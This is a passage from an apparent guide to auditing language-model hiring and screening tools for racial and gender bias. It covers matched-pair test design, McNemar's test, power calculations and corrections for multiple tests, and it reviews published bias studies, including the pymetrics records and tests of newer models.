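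Lukk (2026) found in *FairFund-Bench* that, across 14 models judging requests for charitable aid, minority applicants did better than White ones when the models rated requests individually, but some minority groups did worse when the models ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal when they tested five newer models on hiring, lending and medical triage. Their rankings allowed ties, and they suggest that forcing models to put equal applicants in order may have caused part of the original result.

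Another problem with side-by-side tests is that their purpose is obvious when the applications are identical except for the name. Lukk had models divide $10,000 among applicants and found an average racial gap of $36 when the requests were otherwise identical and $121 when they also differed in content. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models tied every set of otherwise identical applications, including sets that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't show whether the models treat racial groups equally. A better side-by-side test mixes applications of different quality and rotates the names so that, over the whole test, each group has each application and each position equally often.

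An auditor should use the output format the tool uses, and can add individual scores to help explain a gap in the shortlist.

### Test cases with a known right answer

A tool that picks applicants at random would pass a test for equal treatment. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore test both whether a model treats equal applicants equally and whether it can recognise the better applicant.

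One method starts from a job description, which a language model splits into required and preferred qualifications. It then writes a base résumé that meets exactly the required ones. To make a stronger applicant, it adds one, two or three preferred qualifications, and to make a weaker one, it removes the same number of required ones. The stronger applicant has every qualification the weaker one has and more, so which is better qualified does not depend on a recruiter's opinion. To make an equally qualified pair, the method rewords the base résumé without changing the qualifications and adds different signals of race or sex.

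The model may choose either applicant or decline to choose. This gives two measures:

- Criterion validity is the share of unequal pairs in which the model picks the better applicant.
- Discriminant validity is the share of equal pairs in which it declines to choose.

A coin flip would score 0.5 on the first and 0 on the second. These are some of the results for software engineering jobs:

| Model and prompt | Criterion validity | Discriminant validity |
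|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original prompt | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, original prompt | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 12B, original prompt | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 3 12B, prompt reworded by a person | 0.69 | 0.89 |

On a fairness test alone, Llama would score almost as high as GPT-5. But Llama often declined to choose even when one applicant was better, and across all the jobs in the main test it identified the better applicant in only about half the pairs that differed by one qualification. The two Gemma rows matter most for a prompt audit because they show the effect of rewording the prompt. The new wording made Gemma much better at treating equal applicants equally but much worse at recognising a stronger one, so an employer who measured only the first effect would have considered it an improvement.

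Many hiring tools do not let the model decline to choose between candidates. When the model must choose, Castleman and colleagues compare how often it picks each group from pairs of equally qualified candidates. An unbiased model should pick each group about half the time. Most models picked White men least often, while GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

The method's right answers are only as reliable as the list of qualifications they are based on. In one case, the stronger applicant differed from the weaker one by a sentence claiming "technical curiosity and passion", and six of nine models declined to choose. The method counts that as an error, though many recruiters would also have declined. An auditor adapting the method should use qualifications that the employer can defend as relevant to the job.

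### Synthetic and real applications

Synthetic applications let the auditor control their contents and avoid using real applicants' personal data. They can also be new, whereas a model may have seen public résumés in training. But they tend to be tidier than real ones. When Castleman and colleagues adapted résumés that people had posted on Reddit, criterion validity for software engineering fell by 0.09 on average.

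The model that writes the résumés can also affect the result. When the applicants differed by two qualifications, GPT-4o-mini found the better one in 90% of pairs written by Gemini but 74% of those written by Claude. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) recommends using one family of models to write the applications and another to judge them, in case a model favours its own style. An auditor can choose both models in a rebuilt test, but can change only the one that writes the applications when testing a deployed tool.

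For most employers, the best test material would be their own past applications, with identifying details removed and test signals added. These keep the awkward formatting and odd career paths of real applications. Unaltered applications are still needed to measure selection rates, as with the rule on employment gaps.

### Test conditions that hide discrimination

*Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh et al., 2024) describes four experiments in which a reasonable-looking test could lead a buyer to choose the wrong system.

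The first concerned a model that summarised résumés for a hiring manager. The researchers used GPT-4o to write 250 résumés for a social work job and made four versions of each, with a White, a Black, an Asian and a Hispanic name. Five small models summarised them. On ROUGE, a standard measure of how much wording a summary shares with a reference text, each model's scores differed by no more than 0.02 between groups. Llama-2-7B had the highest average score, so a buyer might have chosen it. But when a larger model acted as the hiring manager, interview rates based on Llama-2-7B's summaries differed by 5.2 percentage points, with White applicants ahead of Black and Hispanic ones. For Gemma-2-2B, the gap was under 2 points.

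To find the source of the gap, the researchers hid the names from Llama-2-7B and showed them only to the simulated manager. The gap fell from 5.2 points to 2 (38.4% versus 36.4%), which suggests that most of it came from the summaries. The original gap was only 13 of 250 applicants, and the simulated manager's answers included a lot of randomness. Even so, an auditor should measure who gets an interview, because similar text scores do not guarantee similar interview rates.

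The second experiment examined red teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to provoke harmful output. Zollo and colleagues had seven models each write 1,000 hostile question templates, filled in "women" as the target, and put the questions to four chatbots. Llama3-8B looked the most prone to toxic answers about women across the seven sets, but the least prone when only Mistral-7B's questions were used. A vendor could unintentionally choose a question set that makes its product look good, so a single red-team result is weak evidence for ranking products.

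In the third, the researchers compared single questions with longer conversations. Two attacking models each supplied 1,000 hostile questions about gay people, which the researchers put to two versions of Gemma after zero, one, three or five ordinary exchanges about school mathematics or medicine. The smaller version looked worse when the hostile question came first, but the larger version was consistently worse in the longer conversations.

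In hiring, single-turn tests are enough for a tool that sends a separate request for each applicant, and they are inexpensive and easy to repeat. If a recruiter discusses twenty applicants with an assistant in one session, the auditor needs a multi-turn test, because earlier remarks stay in the model's input. The auditor can script the recruiter's side and replay the same conversation for both halves of each pair.

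The fourth experiment varied guidance scale, a setting users can change in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3. The researchers generated 128 images for each of four groups of women at settings from 3 to 13 and had a classifier score how sexualised the images were. At 3, the groups had similar scores. From 7 upwards, images of Latina women scored far higher than those of the other groups, whose scores barely changed. Hiring tools lack this setting but may let customers change the temperature or the cut-off score, so an auditor should test the settings customers use as well as the default.

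### Inside the vendor's product or outside it

Testing inside the product covers everything used to process an application, including document parsing, retrieved text and any intermediate summary. An auditor who rebuilt only the final decision step in the résumé-summary experiment would have missed the step that seems to have caused most of the gap. However, a customer usually can't remove a line from the vendor's template or keep the model version constant.

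An auditor can run ablations by rebuilding the prompt outside the product, but the copy may lack something, such as a hidden instruction or a rule applied after the model answers. To check, the auditor can run the same few hundred applications through the copy and the product. If the scores or decisions differ by more than repeated runs of the product do, the copy is incomplete and its ablation results may not apply to the product. The best arrangement is a test version of the product in which the vendor can switch off individual lines of the prompt, and a buyer can ask for that in the contract.

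### How design errors appear in the data

Most design errors leave a recognisable pattern:

| Error | What appears in the results |
|---|---|
| Groups received different applications | A gap that barely changes when the instruction does |
| Candidate order was fixed | Wins follow list position and change when the order is reversed |
| The pairs were too obvious | Almost everything ties, including pairs that differ only in a hobby |
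| The group signal was too weak | No instruction has any effect, and the model cannot identify the group |
| The applications were too strong or too weak | Nearly everyone passes, or nearly everyone fails, under every version |
| The model changed during the test | Scores shift on one date, even for the unchanged prompt |
| There were too few repeats | Two runs of the same prompt differ as much as the groups do |
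| The analysis was chosen afterwards | The finding depends on one exclusion or one cut-off |

Vohra and Ravikiran caught the first error in their own work. Their schedule for assigning names had put Black names on weaker applications. Under the original instruction, those applications averaged 2.96 out of 5, against 3.39 for the others. Under a reworded instruction, Black-named applications averaged 3.01 and White-named ones 3.43, which on its own looked like a penalty caused by the wording. When the researchers compared the same applications under both instructions, the effect of the rewording was close to zero.

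Controls help catch errors that nobody has thought of. One is a placebo, which compares cases with no group difference, such as two sets of White men's names, so any gap it finds is a false alarm. Yashwant and colleagues included a neutral version of each résumé, and one of their nine measures gave a borderline warning about that version, which suggests that the measure was picking up ordinary variation in the rankings.

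The other control is a planted disparity, in which the auditor adds a known penalty for one group and checks whether the analysis finds it. When Vohra and Ravikiran planted a penalty of 0.50 of a rank position in their triage rankings, they recovered 0.48, and when they planted 0.25, they recovered 0.19. At 0.10 and below, they could not distinguish the penalty from chance. If an audit of that sensitivity finds no gap, it can rule out a large effect of an instruction but not a small one.

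## Calculating whether a difference is real and how large it is

After running a test, the auditor has to calculate how large the gap between groups is and whether chance alone could plausibly have produced it. This takes more than one figure, because a large gap could be due to chance if it is based on only a handful of applicants, while a small gap can be almost certainly real.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

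For real applicants, the usual starting point is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

In the earlier example of a rule against employment gaps, the tool advanced 180 of 200 men and 140 of 200 women. The impact ratio for women is 70% ÷ 90%, or 0.78, which fails the four-fifths rule.

That rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC (1978) adopted with three other US agencies. The guidelines allow exceptions. A smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

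The guidelines may not last much longer. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that they are unconstitutional, and OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed them from its hiring rules. The EEOC planned to withdraw the interpretive parts starting in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. Withdrawal would not change Title VII, and New York City separately requires employers to publish impact ratios for automated hiring tools.

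The ratio has two weaknesses as a measurement. It does not account for the number of applicants. If a tool advances 5 of 20 White applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.60, but advancing one more Black applicant would raise it to 0.80. The ratio also depends on how selective the tool is. A gap of 4 percentage points gives a ratio of 0.91 when the rates are 47% and 43%, and 0.60 when they are 10% and 6%.

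### The difference in rates

The auditor should therefore also report the plain difference between two selection rates, p₁ and p₂, with a 95% confidence interval. For separate groups of n₁ and n₂ applicants, the interval is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

If auditors repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true difference. For the employment-gap rule, the difference is 20 points, with an interval from 12 to 28. For the two groups of 20 applicants, the difference is 10 points, but the interval runs from about 15 points in favour of Black applicants to 35 points against them. The formula is only a rough guide for groups that small, but the wide interval shows that 40 decisions provide little evidence about the true difference.

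### A worked example with matched pairs

Matched pairs need a different calculation, because the two applications in a pair have the same content and usually get the same decision. Suppose an auditor wants to know what the line "Score culture fit from 1 to 10" does in the prompt for the backend engineering post. The auditor runs 1,000 pairs with the line and a separate sample of 1,000 pairs without it. In every pair, one application has a name that suggests a White applicant and the other has a name that suggests a Black applicant. These are the invented results:

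| | Line present | Line removed |
|---|---|---|
| Both advanced | 380 | 400 |
| Neither advanced | 480 | 464 |
| Only the White-named application advanced | 90 | 70 |
| Only the Black-named application advanced | 50 | 66 |
| Selection rate, White-named | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Selection rate, Black-named | 43.0% | 46.6% |
| Gap | 4.0 points | 0.4 points |

With the line present, the impact ratio is 43.0 ÷ 47.0, or 0.915, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule comfortably.

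McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the pairs that split. If names made no difference, a split pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Call the number of pairs in which only the White-named application advanced b, and the number in which only the Black-named one did c. The statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (90 − 50)² / 140 = 11.4

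If names made no difference, the probability of a split at least this uneven (the p-value) would be about 0.0007. When fewer than about 25 pairs have differing results, the auditor should calculate the coin-toss probability exactly instead of using this formula.

The interval for the gap also has to allow for the pairing. With n pairs, it is:

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

That gives 4.0 points, with an interval from 1.7 to 6.3. An auditor who used the formula for separate groups would get an interval from −0.4 to 8.4 and might report that the test found no difference. That interval is wider because the formula includes the variation between strong and weak applications, most of which pairing removes.

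So the gap is real, even though the tool passes the four-fifths rule. Without the line, McNemar's statistic is (70 − 66)²/136, or 0.12, with a p-value of 0.73. Almost as many pairs split as before, but they split nearly evenly, as they would if the model were simply inconsistent about borderline applicants.

The line's estimated effect is the difference between the two gaps, 4.0 − 0.4 = 3.6 points. Each gap has a standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary from one sample to the next. The standard error is 1.18 points with the line and 1.17 without it. Because the samples are separate, the standard error of the effect is √(1.18² + 1.17²), or about 1.66 points. Dividing 3.6 by 1.66 gives a z-score of about 2.2, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.03. The 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 6.8 points.

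The evidence that the line causes the gap is much weaker than the evidence that the gap exists. The line might account for nearly all of the gap or for only a tenth of it. An employer can reasonably delete a vague line on that evidence, since it loses almost nothing by doing so. But it should test the new prompt before announcing that the problem is gone.

Running the same 1,000 pairs under both versions would usually give a more precise estimate. The two gaps are then no longer independent, so the auditor calculates how much the gap within each pair changed when the line was removed, and then finds the average change and its standard error across all the pairs.

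### How many pairs are enough

The number of pairs needed depends on the smallest effect the auditor wants to detect. The table assumes that 14% of pairs split, as in the example, and that the auditor wants an 80% chance of getting a p-value below 0.05 if the effect is real.

| Size of effect | Pairs to detect a gap in one prompt | Pairs per version to detect a line's effect |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 170 | 340 |
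| 4 points | 690 | 1,370 |
| 2 points | 2,750 | 5,490 |
| 1 point | 11,000 | 22,000 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many pairs. Measuring a line's effect with separate samples takes four times as many pairs in total as measuring a gap of the same size, because both versions contribute uncertainty. The invented audit was a little too small. If the line's true effect were 3.6 points, 1,000 pairs per version would detect it only about 58% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would take about 1,700 pairs per version.

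More requests help only if they add new information. Suppose the auditor has 200 pairs, runs each five times at a temperature of 0, and gets the same answers every time. In 18 pairs only the White-named application advances, and in 10 only the Black-named one does. McNemar's statistic is 64/28, or 2.3, and the p-value is 0.13. If the auditor counts every run as a new pair, the totals become 90 and 50, the same as in the worked example, and the p-value drops to 0.0007 even though the auditor has tested no new applications.

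At higher temperatures the repeats differ somewhat, but they still share a résumé and a pair of names. An auditor can safely handle this by averaging the repeats for each pair and analysing the 200 averages. The same problem arises when an auditor puts many names on a few profiles, as Vohra and Ravikiran did with 40 names on 12 profiles. That design can measure the effect of names on those 12 profiles very precisely, but it provides weak evidence about everyone who might apply.

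### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

An audit of the same tool with 100 pairs might find 9 that split in favour of the White-named application and 5 in favour of the Black-named one. The gap would still be 4 points, but the exact p-value would be 0.42. A vendor could truthfully report "no statistically significant difference" when a larger audit would find one, and testing fewer pairs would make this more likely.

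Reporting the interval is less misleading, because its range of −3 to 11 points shows that this small audit has ruled out very little. For the 1,000 pairs without the culture-fit line, the interval runs from −1.9 to 2.7 points. To claim that a gap is negligible, the auditor should decide beforehand what size would matter and then check that the whole interval falls within that limit. The version without the line would meet a limit of 3 points in either direction, but not a limit of 2.

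In a very large test, even a small gap can be statistically significant. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* used 24,024 pairs per model. With that many pairs, and the same share of split pairs as here, a gap of half a percentage point would be significant. Whether a gap that small matters depends on how many people apply and what they lose.

### Testing many lines and groups

An audit of six lines and five groups involves 30 comparisons. If none of the lines had any effect, a threshold of 0.05 would produce 1.5 false alarms on average. The chance of at least one false alarm would be about 79% if the comparisons were independent.

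The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0017. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/30, the second with 0.05 × 2/30, and so on. The largest p-value that falls under its threshold counts as a finding, along with every smaller one.

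Suppose that in 30 comparisons the four smallest p-values are 0.0007, 0.002, 0.004 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. Bonferroni keeps only the first. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the first three, whose thresholds are 0.0017, 0.0033 and 0.005, but not the fourth, which would have to be under 0.0067. The culture-fit line's p-value was 0.03. That would be fair evidence if the auditor had named the line as the main comparison before the test. If it was just one of the more striking of the 30 results, it would be a reason to run another test.

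### Four million applications and the trouble with averages

The largest study of deployed hiring algorithms shows how much an audit's results depend on which decisions the auditor combines. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, the vendor in the Northeastern University audit discussed earlier. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

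In these assessments, applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. Pymetrics did not use language models or résumés. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5.

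With all positions pooled, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90, so the vendor as a whole passes the four-fifths rule. An earlier analysis by pymetrics's researchers also used pooled figures and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

Bommasani and colleagues then separately tested each position for which at least 30 applicants had reported their race. They counted adverse impact only when the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference in rates was statistically significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

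| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Almost 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one position with adverse impact against Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants to the affected positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, about 41,000 more applications would have gone forward. Without the correction for multiple tests, the number of positions with adverse impact would have been much larger, at 136 for Black applicants and 46 for Hispanic applicants.

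Computing and mathematical jobs, the category closest to the backend engineering post, show the same masking on a smaller scale. The combined impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, but 8 of the 48 positions tested had adverse impact.

Averaging across jobs can hide gaps that run in opposite directions, because they cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose the tool advances 60% of Black and 40% of White applicants for warehouse jobs, and 30% and 50% for finance jobs. If each group's applicants are split evenly between the two types of job, both groups have an overall rate of 45%. The ratio of the Black rate to the White rate is then 1.0 overall but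 0.6 in finance.

Pooling jobs can also create a gap that doesn't exist in any of them. Suppose a system advances 60% of both Black and White applicants for one job, and 20% of each group for another. If most White applicants apply for the first job and most Black applicants apply for the second, the pooled rates will differ widely.

The study has limits as a guide to prompt audits. Bommasani and colleagues warn that game-based screening may differ from résumé screening, and their records came from only one vendor. About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups, so the researchers expect that they undercounted adverse impact. They had no data on applicant quality, how well the models predicted performance, or whom the employers hired. The study also compares selection rates among real applicants, so it cannot identify what in a model produced a gap, whereas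 an ablation could. Its lesson about pooling is arithmetic, however, and applies to any screening tool.

### Intersectional groups

Averaging across men and women can hide gaps in the same way. In a test of the pymetrics records by sex alone, only 0.6% of women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against women. When Bommasani and colleagues looked at race and sex together, 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and the figure for Black men was 35.4%.

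Part of that rise may come from the method. The impact ratio compares every group with the group that has the highest selection rate, and splitting applicants into more, smaller groups makes it more likely that one will have an unusually high rate by chance. An auditor using matched pairs can avoid this by choosing the comparison in advance, for example Black women against White men with the same résumé. Each intersectional group also needs enough pairs. Dividing the 1,000 pairs in the worked example equally between men's and women's names would widen the margin of error from 2.3 points to about 3.3 for each half.

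### Auditing each job's prompt separately

Pymetrics trained its models for particular roles. A hiring tool built on a language model may use the same model for every job, but the job description and the employer's criteria change. An audit of the vendor's template with one sample job description therefore covers only that job. Combining results across jobs can hide differences that run in opposite directions. If the backend job splits 90 to 50 in favour of White-named applications and a support job splits 50 to 90, the combined split is 140 to 140 and the McNemar statistic is zero.

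In HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Sarah Bana, a researcher on the pymetrics study, advises employers to require selection rates by position and demographic group in their contracts. Many jobs attract too few applicants for those rates to mean much. Matched pairs are most useful for these jobs, because an auditor can run 1,000 pairs even when only 40 people applied.

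For an employer with 60 open posts, testing 1,000 pairs per post would take 120,000 requests for a single comparison under one version of the prompt. The auditor could instead start with 100 pairs per post. Together, these would measure the average gap to within about one point, but each post's own gap only to within about seven, so some posts would rank among the worst by chance. The auditor should retest the worst-ranked posts with new pairs and estimate their gaps from the new results alone, because the first results were used to select them.

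## What tests have found about prompts and unequal treatment

Published tests have produced conflicting results about which groups language models favour. Many use one fixed prompt, so they can measure a gap between groups but cannot show whether an instruction caused it.

### Telling the model who is asking

In the *Position is Power* experiments, Neumann and colleagues changed what the prompt said about the user. They tested a larger and a smaller model from each of three companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They chose 50 descriptors for the user, such as "Black", "Socialist" and "Union Leader", mostly from the kinds of personal data that EU law treats as especially sensitive. Each model then worked under five conditions:

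- The prompt contained nothing about the user's identity.
- The system prompt stated it ("You are talking to" a Christian, for example).
- The user's message stated it ("I am" a Christian).
- The system prompt hinted at it through the user's likes, habits and values.
- The user's message gave the same hints.

In the first experiment, each model wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups for each kind of user. A separate program scored how negative each text was. For every group described, the researchers calculated a range:

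range = most negative score for any user − least negative score for any user

Suppose a model's descriptions of centrists score 0.70 when the user is a socialist, 0.10 when the user is a centrist, and something in between for everyone else. The range is 0.60. The researchers averaged the ranges over all 50 groups, then subtracted the average for the user's message from the average for the system prompt. A positive result means that descriptions varied more when the identity was in the system prompt. These are the results when the prompt stated the identity outright:

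| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o) | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.062 | 0.197 |

The paper's introduction reports more bias from system prompts "across all models", but for GPT-4o-mini the placement made practically no difference. When the prompt only hinted at the identity, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B's result was −0.041, a small difference in the opposite direction. The range also depends only on the two most extreme users, so one odd answer can change it a lot.

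Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the largest difference between system prompts and user messages. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, the model wrote that centrists "maintain the status quo that perpetuates economic inequality". When the user's message gave the same identity, the model described centrists neutrally, as people who draw ideas from both left and right.

However, the two placements also used different words. The system prompt included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's message did not. A model that wrote about centrists from a socialist's point of view was arguably following that instruction. Testing the effect of position alone would therefore require the same sentences in both places.

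In the second experiment, the models ranked people or projects competing for something scarce. The 40 scenarios covered eight areas, including loans, housing and healthcare. Each scenario had four cases, each stronger than a common baseline in one respect. In the job application scenario, for example, one candidate had closely matching experience and another had more advanced education.

To compare two rankings, the researchers used Kendall's tau, which counts how many pairs of cases appear in the same order in both. Without ties, the formula is:

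τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings, is 1 when they are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked four candidates for an organ transplant in the order A, B, C, D when the user's message described the user as Black, and A, C, B, D when the system prompt did. Only B and C changed places, so five of the six pairs kept their order and one reversed, giving a tau of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. When the description was in the system prompt, the model also wrote its answer in an imitation of Black American speech.

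When the identity was stated outright, putting it in the system prompt moved rankings further from the no-identity baseline than putting it in the user's message, except with Claude 3.5 Haiku. When it was only hinted at, the larger models' rankings moved further with the user's message. Tau measures how much a ranking changed, not whether anyone was treated worse, and the researchers had deliberately kept demographic details out of the cases. The baseline also had only one ranking per scenario, so some of the change may be ordinary variation between runs.

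The main limit for hiring is that the experiments varied the identity of the person asking, not the person being judged. In a screening tool, the person asking is the recruiter. The results suggest that a stored profile of the recruiter could affect how the tool ranks applicants, but they do not show that the tool would treat a Black applicant worse than a White one. All six models date from 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them, so the figures are poor estimates for a tool in use now.

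### Two hiring tests from 2024

Tests that vary the applicant's identity are closer to what an employer needs. In one of the best known, published in 2024, Wilson and Caliskan found a strong preference for white-associated names. They summarise the study in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025). They tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a long list of numbers instead of writing a reply. Texts with similar content get similar lists, so software can rank résumés by how closely their lists match the job description's.

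The researchers put different names at the top of 554 résumés, compared the résumés with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the top 10% of matches for each job. Each test covered one model and one occupation, and checked whether one group's names appeared among the selected résumés significantly more often than another's. White-associated names appeared significantly more often in 85.1% of the race tests, and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Men's names appeared significantly more often in 51.9% of the gender tests, and women's in 11.1%. In every test comparing white men's names with Black men's, white men's names appeared significantly more often.

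These percentages are shares of tests, not selection rates. Any statistically significant difference counts the same, whether one group got slightly more than its share of places or nearly all of them. Differences in how common the names were could also explain part of the gap. To reflect the US population, Wilson and Caliskan chose white-associated names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black men's names, and models may handle rare names differently from common ones. Wilson and Caliskan also used ten wordings of the screening instruction, but their summary combines the results, so it does not show the effect of any one wording.

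Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, found smaller gaps, mostly in the opposite direction. They obtained applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district through a public records request and kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. For each application, they gave a language model the job requirements, the résumé and an interview transcript, and asked it for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

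The first test used GPT-3.5 and the unaltered applications, and the result depended on the cut-off score. If only a 5 counted as selection, Black and Hispanic applicants had higher selection rates than White applicants. If a 4 was enough, White applicants had the higher rate, and at 3 the groups were nearly equal. With 801 applicants, the estimates were imprecise, but they show how an employer's choice of cut-off can change which group appears disadvantaged.

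The researchers then made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of two sexes and four racial groups, and gave them to eight models. The models rated women moderately higher than men. They also generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones, though the gaps were smaller in Mistral's models.

Gaebler and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-3.5 with several reworded prompts, one that did not ask for a written summary first, and one that told the model to follow EEOC anti-discrimination guidelines. In further runs, they withheld the interview or replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. The general pattern held each time. This is some of the best evidence that a gap can persist when the prompt changes, but it comes from a single model. None of the changes altered what the model was supposed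 to look for in a teacher, so the result may not hold for a new criterion such as culture fit.

### Newer models and the reversal

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* compared fourteen models released between 2023 and 2026, using postings for entry-level jobs at large US companies. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, advanced White-named applicants 2.12 percentage points more often than Black-named applicants with the same profile. Keita and colleagues cite a field experiment that found a similar gap among human employers. In that experiment, employers received over 83,000 applications and contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often.

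None of the thirteen newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those results did not survive a correction for multiple tests. The other four showed no clear gap. Among the twelve newer models tested for sex, ten favoured women and two showed no clear gap. The table gives a selection, with each gap in percentage points:

| Model | Race | Sex |
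|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 for White names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 for women |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 for Black names | 1.85 for women |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.01 for Black names | 0.84 for women |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No clear gap | 0.53 for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

The paper interprets this as a reversal between generations of models and suggests that it was caused by changes in later training, the stage in which developers teach a model how to behave. It proposes that developers may have overcorrected before getting closer to neutral. That is plausible, but the comparison includes only one older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, which was unusually lenient. It advanced 91% of applicants, so its gap depends entirely on who was in the remaining 9%. The two Llama models were released within months of each other but had quite different race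 gaps, so a model's release date is a poor guide to its bias.

The paper also concludes that bias depends partly on how a user prompts the model. That may well be true, but the audit gave every model the same prompt, so its results are not evidence for it.

*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, tested how 20 models chose between two people. Rozado submitted each pair of documents twice, swapping the gender labels and names the second time. In twelve scenarios with desirable outcomes, such as a promotion or a mortgage, the models picked the woman 56.4% of the time. In another twelve with undesirable outcomes, such as a layoff or an eviction, they picked the man 51.3% of the time. A model that simply preferred women should have spared them from layoffs about as often as it promoted them. The preference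 therefore seems to depend on what the prompt asks the model to decide, though the documents also differed between the two sets of scenarios.

These percentages are not comparable with the callback gaps in the table. Rozado's models had to pick one of two people, so even a slight preference could decide the choice when the two were closely matched. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, a model could advance both applicants or neither.

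The order of the candidates mattered about as much as their gender. In the desirable scenarios of the gender experiment, the models chose the first person listed 57.2% of the time. Men and women came first equally often, so the order did not create the gender gap. A real tool might not balance the order this way. If it listed applicants alphabetically, people with surnames early in the alphabet would have an advantage, and those surnames may be more common in some ethnic groups than in others.

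Vohra and Ravikiran also found that being listed first gave a candidate an advantage as large as any demographic difference they measured. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups, across hiring, lending and medical triage, remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

### Summaries of care records

Outside employment, *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested how language models summarise social workers' long notes on older people's needs. British councils have started using models to condense these notes for the staff who arrange care. Rickman took descriptions of 617 people from a London council's records and made a male and a female version of each, leaving out notes that would not make sense with the sex changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024, and two older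 models then summarised both versions.

Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women on any measure, but Gemma did. In Gemma's summaries, words about physical health appeared 15,065 times for men and 14,391 times for women, although the original notes were the same. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one pair of summaries, the man's listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications". Rickman checked whether Gemma had invented the men's illnesses and found that it had mostly left out the women's.

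A test of tone alone would have been misleading here. Gemma's summaries were more positive about women because they mentioned fewer of the women's problems, and a more positive summary can be more harmful to someone being assessed for care. The same caution applies to the sentiment scores in Neumann and colleagues' first experiment, since a more negative description is not always worse for the person described.

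Rickman did not measure how much care anyone received. It is reasonable to fear that differences in wording lead to unequal services, but his study did not test this. He varied the model and the maximum length of the summary, but not the instruction. Allowing the gender gap in tone to vary with the length limit did not significantly improve his statistical model. The choice between Gemma and Llama 3 clearly mattered, and a council could make it without ever seeing a gender-related word in a prompt.

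### Why the results disagree

Differences between newer and older models cannot fully explain why aud
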